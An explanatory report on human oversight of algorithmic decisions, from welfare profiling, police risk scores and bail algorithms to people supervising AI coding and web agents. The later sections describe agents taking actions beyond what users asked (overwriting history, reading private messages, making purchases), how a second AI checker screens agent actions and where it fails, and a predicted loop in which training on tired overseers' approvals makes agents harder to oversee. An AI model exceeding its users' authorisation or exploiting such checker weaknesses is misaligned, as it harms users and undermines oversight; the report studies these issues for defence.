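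A decline in doctors' performance without AI is also not necessarily harmful. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, as people did after calculators appeared. They thought this was safe only if hospitals preserved the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. Their recommendations resemble the plan in which caseworkers decide one claim in ten unaided.

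### Trying to make reviewers better

A short lesson may not help reviewers notice AI errors, though many organisations begin with training. In a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, high-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted about half of the wrong ones. Reading a text about ChatGPT's limits did not significantly reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, but it led them to ignore more of the correct ones. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module on checking AI judgements, cites the experiment as a reason why advice to be more sceptical often disappoints. The module also cites Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, who found that people's attitudes to AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic characteristic, and that sceptics caught more errors. An office might therefore gain more from choosing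 its reviewers carefully than from giving them a short lesson.

Explanations help if they make an answer easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants relied less on wrong answers in hard mazes when the explanation let them verify the route quickly. By this standard, "household income" is a poor explanation, while "brother living at this address, last confirmed in 2023" gives the caseworker something to check. But explanations can also persuade people to defer to the AI. In the work described by Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model when they saw its explanation before making up their own minds.

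Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for accuracy. But in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, Beck and colleagues found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Besides fear of blame, this is another reason for the benefits office not to require written explanations only for overrides.

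Reviewers may not learn from seeing what happens after their decisions. Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues gave doctors an AI's classification of how sensitive patients were to a treatment. In one, patients healed just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice this, although they could see the results. Caseworkers get much poorer feedback, usually months late and only about applicants who appeal.

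Planted errors would give reviewers quicker feedback. Neely recommends them, along with thresholds at which the machine must pass the decision to a person. Airports already insert images of weapons into luggage scans for a similar purpose. Wolfe's results suggest that planted errors might also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who reviews sixty files a day sees about one real error a day, and one planted error a day would roughly double that.

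It takes a while to learn much about any one caseworker from planted errors. A caseworker who catches 8 of 20 in a month has an observed catch rate of 40 per cent, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. If ten caseworkers catch 80 of 200, the range for the office is much narrower, roughly 33 to 47 per cent. Even this estimate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. For example, an office that plants only impossible birth dates won't learn how often its caseworkers notice outdated household records.

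Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded in their radiology paper that, unless radiologists could learn to weigh AI predictions properly, it would usually be best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, rather than to a person assisted by AI. Another possibility is to swap the roles. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, people who worked with AI in healthcare worried about having to cross-check every area it highlighted on a chest X-ray, and some preferred an AI that checked their own readings for errors. Doctors would then stay in practice, and the AI would do the part that requires constant attention. But the office bought the program mainly to save staff time, and this arrangement would save little.

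### From the laboratory to the office

These experiments are the closest available substitute for running the same office under different arrangements. People caught more errors when checking was easier or when they were paid more for accuracy, and managers can change both. This is evidence against the view that human review inevitably fails, but no remedy tested so far comes close to making reviewers catch every error.

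Reviewers may notice a smaller share of errors at work than in the laboratory. Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and they usually encounter far more errors than they would at work. Every proposed mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, and the heart-sound AI was wrong in at least one case in ten. The invented benefits program, by comparison, is wrong in one suspension out of fifty. Neely doubts that a claims assessor approving fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. Fatigue and a supervisor's targets would probably make the assessor do worse.

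In other respects the laboratory makes the task harder. A physician at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a caseworker with enough time can call the applicant. Professionals also learn a system's habits over months, while a participant may see it for only an hour. Mistakes at work have consequences, whereas the Greek teachers were marking an exercise in a survey that earned a charity 50 cents, and no student's grade depended on it.

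Experiments of this kind also begin once the error is in front of the reviewer. If caseworkers overruled wrong recommendations as often as the physicians reading mammograms did (52 to 67 per cent of the time), they would do much better than those in the invented example. But if a fifth of errors still took effect before anyone opened the file, and a tenth of corrections still failed to hold, the office would remove only about 75 to 96 of its 200 wrongful suspensions. Researchers have to study records of real decisions to find out how often officials reject recommendations under ordinary pressure, but those records seldom show which recommendations were wrong.

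## How officials and professionals use AI recommendations in practice

Records of real decisions show how often staff override a program, but as with the two caseworkers who never rejected anything, the same rate can have different causes. Suppose three benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to suspend a claim, and the caseworkers in each office reject 40, an override rate of 4 per cent. In the first office, the program made 40 mistakes and the caseworkers caught them all. In the second, it made 200 mistakes, and the caseworkers caught only 40 because they had time to read only a fifth of the files. In the third, it also made 200 mistakes, but the caseworkers chose which recommendations to reject roughly at random, so only about eight of their rejections were right.

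Researchers can tell such offices apart when something outside the staff's control varies. A court may assign cases to judges almost at random, so that large differences in results must come from the judges. A legislature may change the rules for only some cases. Or a program may develop a fault that staff don't know about, which has the same effect as planting errors in real cases. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret the override rate using other evidence about the program and its users.

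### Two systems that staff rarely overruled

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, according to how close they seemed to finding work. The group determined what help a person could apply for. The program used 24 pieces of information, and a clerk entered 16 of them during an interview. About two-thirds of people went into the middle group, which could apply for most kinds of help. About 30 per cent went into a group for people with serious difficulties, which in practice received little.

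Clerks could change the result but seldom did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which they changed just under 1 per cent of results. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share below 4 per cent.

The program was not good enough to explain such low figures. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, found that the program's data on unemployed people were unreliable and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. The ministry had decided roughly what share of people should be in each group, at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent, and later 15, 70 and 15. A person's group therefore depended partly on a national quota, which no clerk could detect by interviewing that person.

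Working conditions better explain why clerks followed the program's choice. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. They had to give reasons only if they departed from the program's choice. Dislike of the program did not outweigh these pressures. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

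But the override rate also did not capture some of the clerks' influence, because they sometimes chose their answers with the result in mind. One question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 answers. A clerk who picked a different obstacle could move a person into another group, and the record would show that she had agreed with the program. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected the effects of policy, organisation, professional norms and technology.

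Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the country's system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the government ended it in 2019 after losing a case in the constitutional court.

Spanish police use VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer more of it. The Interior Ministry introduced a new version in early 2025. The risk score influences how much protection the woman gets. At the lowest levels, officers check on her from time to time, and at the highest, they give her an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in more danger than it indicates.

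Eticas, which audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free internal audit. No internal audit took place, so Eticas examined VioGén from outside, with help from a foundation that supports abused women. Its report, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave about the same figure in 2024, so either practice had hardly changed in ten years or people were still repeating an old number. A passage from Eticas in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked, which suggests that some of the agreement is due to lack of time.

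The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed. VioGén had scored 55 of them as being at negligible or low risk. A low score therefore does not guarantee safety, but 55 out of 98 is not the system's error rate. If 90,000 women had low scores and one in 2,000 was killed, while 10,000 had higher scores and one in 250 was killed, there would be 45 deaths in the first group and 40 in the second. Most victims would have had low scores, even though women with higher scores were eight times as likely to be killed.

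The ministry's figures on repeated violence are more useful because they cover everyone with a given score. About 8 per cent of women at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those at "low" risk reported being harmed again. To judge the officers as well as the program, one would need to know what evidence the officers had about these women when they accepted the score.

### A fault that staff did not know about

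Researchers had that kind of evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that used official records to estimate how likely the family was to have serious trouble later. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the program marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

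For some time, a fault caused the program to read certain records as zero, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some differed enough to change whether a call received the mandatory mark.

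Workers sent investigators in 66 per cent of all marked cases, and in 57 per cent of those that should not have had the mark. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among children with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers had almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher investigated, and around 30 per cent of the others. This extra attention appears to have been justified, because investigators later found that more than half of the investigated children with understated scores needed services, compared with 15 per cent of the others investigated in that range.

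The results show that people can keep considerable influence over decisions even when they need a supervisor's signature to disagree with the program. However, more than half of the wrongly marked cases still led to an investigation, which can frighten a family. The workers also hadn't discovered the fault. They had listened to the caller and could open the original records, which often supported a different decision from the one the score suggested. Like the physicians who rejected a failing AI's answers without realising that it had deteriorated, they corrected individual cases but did not get the program repaired.

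De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it mattered that these workers had learned the job before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) supports this, finding that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Closer agreement is not necessarily worse, since the scores were usually about right. But if experience protected families from the wrong scores, that protection will weaken as the senior workers retire. The same would happen in a benefits office whose recruits have never judged a claim without a score.

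The decisions date from 2016 and 2017, and the county has since changed the tool. According to Allegheny County's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), later versions predict only whether a child will be removed from home. The first version also predicted further calls to the hotline, but a high score for further calls could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

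### Whether overrides improve decisions

Bail decisions allow a more direct test of whether people improve on an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges are legally required to consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm predicts these outcomes and recommends release or detention. The researchers tested whether judges who override the algorithm make better predictions than it does.

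Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the city assigns judges almost at random, so they all see similar defendants. If a strict judge jails people whom a lenient judge would release, the behaviour of the lenient judge's defendants indicates how the strict judge's would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm would also have released 80, and only 14 of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides made outcomes worse. Comparing equal numbers of releases keeps a lenient judge from looking worse just for releasing more people.

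On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The better and worse judges overrode it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified the better judges by their override rates.

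The better and worse judges seem to have used different information from outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to memorable events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail other defendants who posed little risk.

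This is strong evidence against the assumption that more overrides mean better oversight. The court still has a reason to allow overrides, because some judges improve on the algorithm. It could let only those judges override it, but it would need many decisions from each judge to identify them reliably, and it might have trouble explaining the arrangement to the other judges.

Such a test is harder when judges have several legitimate aims, as they do in Virginia's criminal courts. The state gave judges a score that predicted whether a convicted person would reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score influenced sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier version reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, and that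 judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

This was partly because judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old may accept the prediction but reject the sentence it implies. Judged only by predicted risk, this override is a mistake, but many people would consider it just. Bail judges can less easily defend an override this way, because the law restricts them to considering the risks that the algorithm predicts. The benefits office is more like the bail court, as long as its caseworkers are only supposed to determine whether a claim is false.

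### Recent evidence from child protection

The best recent field evidence is more favourable to people. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. The workers could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

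Children whose cases came with a score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams investigated more of the children who were in fact at risk of harm and fewer of those who were in better health, without carrying out more investigations overall or investigating more of the children with high scores. An auditor who measured only how closely the teams followed the score might have concluded that the score had no effect.

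Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had recently changed. The teams' notes are consistent with this. Gains were also larger in complicated cases, where such help should matter most.

The trial did not directly compare workers who had the score with the algorithm acting alone, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a third group in which the algorithm chose the families. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that workers with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm. This estimate is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, but it is plausible. The workers had information from the call that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case with colleagues. They were also trying to prevent harm, while the algorithm predicted foster care placement, which is only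 a rough proxy for harm.

A similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, had much less effect on decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to open the score only after forming an initial view. They took a score that matched their view as confirmation and dismissed one in the middle of the scale as useless. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why it must be wrong, for example because it gave too much weight to old incidents. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

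Some of these explanations were reasonable. The tool did not use the details of the latest report, so its score could not account for a child's injury described there. But the workers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, and many did not know what data the tool used. The transcripts can't show whether they were right to ignore the score. The study was published in January 2026, but the meetings took place before the pandemic, soon after the tool was introduced, and the county has since updated it. Workers also knew that researchers were recording them.

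Polish clerks accepted more than 96 per cent of a poor-quality program's results, while a score had little effect on the teams in Colorado. Both groups had the formal right to disagree. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that an automated recommendation, once installed, determines what officials do. The Colorado teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and discussed it as a group. Their form of oversight costs more than one clerk with a questionnaire, so which of the two is more common may depend on budgets.

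Risk-scoring tools in child welfare appear to have small effects across many counties. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting the tools reduced the number of confirmed maltreatment cases among investigated children by about 1 per cent.

All these systems give staff a score or a category, and most use fairly simple statistics. Many offices now also use language models to summarise case files. This could remove one of the protections that worked in Allegheny County, where staff could disregard a wrong score because they had heard the call and could read the records. A caseworker who sees only a model's summary has no independent account to compare with it. An office could keep the protection by showing staff the original documents alongside the summary and giving them enough time to read the documents.

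### Rules that discourage disagreement

The Polish clerks lacked time and had to justify rejections in writing, and each of these problems makes the other worse. Suppose a caseworker has to close sixty files in an eight-hour day, and needs two minutes to approve a recommendation but ten to reject one with written reasons. Approving everything would take 120 of her 480 minutes, and reading each file for five minutes first would take another 300, leaving 60. Each rejection takes eight minutes more than an approval, so she has time for seven. If she finds an eighth error, she has to stay late, miss her target or let it pass.

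Managers can also set targets for how closely staff follow an algorithm. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length that an algorithm predicted. If the algorithm predicted a total of 1,000 days of care for one employee's patients, the target would allow only ten extra days between them. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was a guide and did not decide what the insurer would cover. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. But a clinician with a similar target would have much the same reason to agree with the algorithm.

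The effect of rules about rejecting a program's recommendations is usually hard to isolate, because organisations tend to introduce the rules and the program together. In Allegheny County, the share of the highest-risk cases that workers investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the county introduced its tool. Some of the increase may have come from the information in the score, and some from the need for a supervisor's approval to reject it.

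In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not demand money for bail from defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate. Judges already had a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and the calculation of risk stayed the same. They could still demand money if they chose. High-risk defendants received no such recommendation, so they served as a comparison group.

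In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants under a policy that introduced algorithmic recommendations. The policy also made judges consider the risk prediction, which some had previously ignored, so the recommendation did not cause all of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the prediction in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

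A further check covered people accused of minor offences who had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the prediction added almost no information. The share who did not have to pay still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation but don't show what judges were thinking. Some may have believed the state now expected them to follow the recommendation. Either way, judges changed their decisions because of a rule about how to respond to the prediction, even though the prediction was no better than before.

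The change may not have lasted. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the 2011 law substantially changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that these effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data cover only 2011 to 2013, so both findings can be right. Kentucky replaced the prediction tool in 2013, and neither study describes the state's courts today.

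Unlike the recommendation in Kentucky, which favoured the defendant, the one in the benefits office favours suspending the payment. The office could show the score without a recommendation, or make payment the default and ask caseworkers to give a reason for suspending it. Either change would probably lead the office to pay more false claims. Stevenson's findings suggest that it should check a year or two later whether caseworkers have gone back to suspending as many people as before.

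## How people supervise AI agents

A caseworker who checks a risk score makes one decision, but an AI agent takes many actions in a row, so the person overseeing it also has to choose when to step in. Suppose the benefits office gives each claim to an agent that can read bank records, send letters and stop payments. The caseworker could approve each action in advance, approve a plan at the start, watch the agent and interrupt it, or inspect the result at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners oversee agents before, during and after the work, and that how closely they do so depends on the risk, their trust in the agent and their available time.

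### What each form of supervision can prevent

If the caseworker must approve every action, he can stop a letter before the agent sends it. But if the agent takes ten actions on each of sixty claims in an eight-hour day, he will get 600 requests, or one every 48 seconds. He may also approve actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, the problem named in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). For example, the agent may need to read an applicant's bank records and email her landlord, but if the caseworker allows both, the agent could send the records to the landlord.

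Approving a plan takes less time and lets him reject a bad approach before the agent acts. For example, he could object to stopping the payment before the applicant has had a chance to reply. However, he has to decide before the agent has opened the bank records, and the agent may depart from the plan when it finds something unexpected.

A supervisor who watches the agent work can respond to surprises if he is looking when they happen and reacts in time. Inspecting only the result takes the least time and is good enough for mistakes he can undo, such as a wrongly stopped payment, but not for a letter that has already accused an applicant of fraud. The result may also look right even if the agent did something along the way that he would never have allowed.

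### Approving one action at a time

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people use agents most. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed.

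The approval rate is as ambiguous as an official's override rate, since most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean catching an error either, because the user may just want something else. But the contrast fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which also studied Claude Code. Across about 400,000 sessions, it found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. People usually know what they want from a program, even if they can't judge every command used to build it.

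Permission requests also tend to be uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

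To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a second AI checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

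Anthropic also reported that the testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. Each tester saw only one altered request, so the study can't show whether some people are consistently good at catching them. Part of the decline over a session could also come from differences between the testers who got through 50 requests and those who didn't. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also reported that business customers using the mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for modest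 flaws in the study to explain. The figures are good evidence that the automated check catches obviously dangerous commands more often than people clicking through ordinary requests do, but not that it beats the best human review.

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60 per cent of these seven. This task was far easier than spotting one bad command among dozens, because there were only 18 requests, they were in plain language,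 and more than a third were for actions the user hadn't asked for. The 60 per cent also doesn't exactly measure how many errors people caught, because some participants may have been glad of an action they hadn't asked for, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed.

Yan also tested standing rules. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds of them. They blocked about 40 per cent of all unwanted actions, fewer than people who decided on each action individually, yet they felt just as much in control.

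### Inspecting the result

A person who waits until the agent has finished is interrupted less but has more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible test to fail, but when the faulty code passed the visible tests, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, although the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

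Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught half the hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a task without mistakes came in between.

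Showing people how the agent got its result may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. Ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which said it had put three items in an online shopping cart, although the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with twelve people. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the benefits office, a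 caseworker who sees a tidy list of steps could similarly conclude that the agent had investigated a claim properly, even if it had read the wrong person's bank records.

### Letting the agent run

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

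Anthropic interprets this as a change in people's strategy, from approving every step to intervening when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

A rough calculation supports the sceptical reading. If a turn has five permission requests and the user has a 3 per cent chance of rejecting each, the rate Anthropic reported in August, the user would reject at least one in about 14 per cent of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). Someone who stops answering requests loses all of those interventions, while the interruption rate rises by only four percentage points. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent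 happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

On the other hand, if people approve about 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, as they did in the August study, an experienced user who stops answering approval requests loses little protection, and may gain some by using the time to watch the agent's overall direction. People who do watch may therefore be putting their oversight where it is more useful, but one regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked.

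The usage data show how often people interrupted the agent but not which dangers they caught or missed, so they can't settle the question. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and that the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Software is also unusually easy to test before release, whereas a caseworker can't run a test to check whether an applicant's brother has moved out.

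Anthropic advised governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and has a commercial interest in this advice, but the evidence on approvals supports it. A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a caseworker whose agents took 600 actions a day would get about five requests and could spend several minutes on each. The share would probably be higher in a benefits office, where agents send more letters and write less code.

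### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. They start from Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice, and add that agents also make supervision harder. The person checking the work usually also wants it finished, and the agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. As they do less of the underlying work, they become less able to tell when a shortcut has failed.

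The most original part of the argument is a feedback loop between tired people and the agents they supervise. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a fluent summary without checking it, the developer may count that as a success, and training will then favour summaries that are easy to approve, which users check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it. So far the loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of the complete loop.

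Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and the organisations that use agents. A developer could group related actions so that the user reviews them together, require an explicit check before a consequential step, or ask the user to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. An organisation could plant errors, enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could also bar people who benefit from an agent's output from approving it. Several of these measures, such as breaks and planted errors, don't rely on the overseer being alert. Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

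They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The second is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that people can trust an explanation too readily and that no display can prevent fatigue over a long shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on the approvals of tired overseers could make agents harder to oversee.

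The evidence is better for fatigue than for a lasting loss of ability. The share of dangerous commands that testers detected fell from 17 to 5 per cent within a single session. That is too quick for them to have lost a skill, and rest might well restore their performance. The Polish and Norwegian studies of colonoscopy had conflicting results on lasting loss. Some evidence also suggests that people can adapt if they get feedback. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 28 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may also have helped. Programming skill mattered in that experiment and experience with agents did not, so regular work without AI looks like one of the better proposals. Recording a view first looks less promising, since it did not help the physicians in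 the heart-sound trial.

### When a second AI does the checking

If people can't review every action an AI agent takes, an organisation can have another AI do it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can take some low-risk actions without review, such as reading files and editing those inside the project. A second AI checks most other actions, including almost all commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second AI sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

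The checker makes mistakes too. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it let through about nine (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a set of changes as consent to overwrite the user's history. The checker wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

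Such a check clearly affects outcomes, but whether people keep any leverage depends on who sets its rules, who sees its refusals and who can turn it off. Anthropic wrote the main instructions for interpreting actions and judging consent, which are the same for every customer. Users can change what the checker treats as trusted, what it blocks and what exceptions it makes. People therefore still have leverage, but much of it belongs to those who write the rules in advance. In the benefits office, the head of service could add a rule against stopping any payment until the applicant has had two weeks to reply. That rule might protect more applicants than a tired caseworker with 600 requests a day could, but a bad rule would harm just as many, and the caseworker might have no way to make an exception.

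When the checker refuses an action, it normally tells the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the job. The system calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. This prevents many needless interruptions, but it could also hide a recurring fault. If an agent in the benefits office tried to stop payments early on every tenth claim and the checker blocked it each time, no applicant would suffer, but the office might not learn about the fault. It could find out by having someone read a weekly list of refusals.

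Referring every refusal to a person may be worse than blocking the action. In one of Yan's groups, an AI reviewed each action and referred all seven unwanted ones to the participants, who approved them 46 per cent of the time. Blocking would have stopped all seven, but the AI also referred three actions that the user's tasks required, and blocking those would have left the work unfinished.

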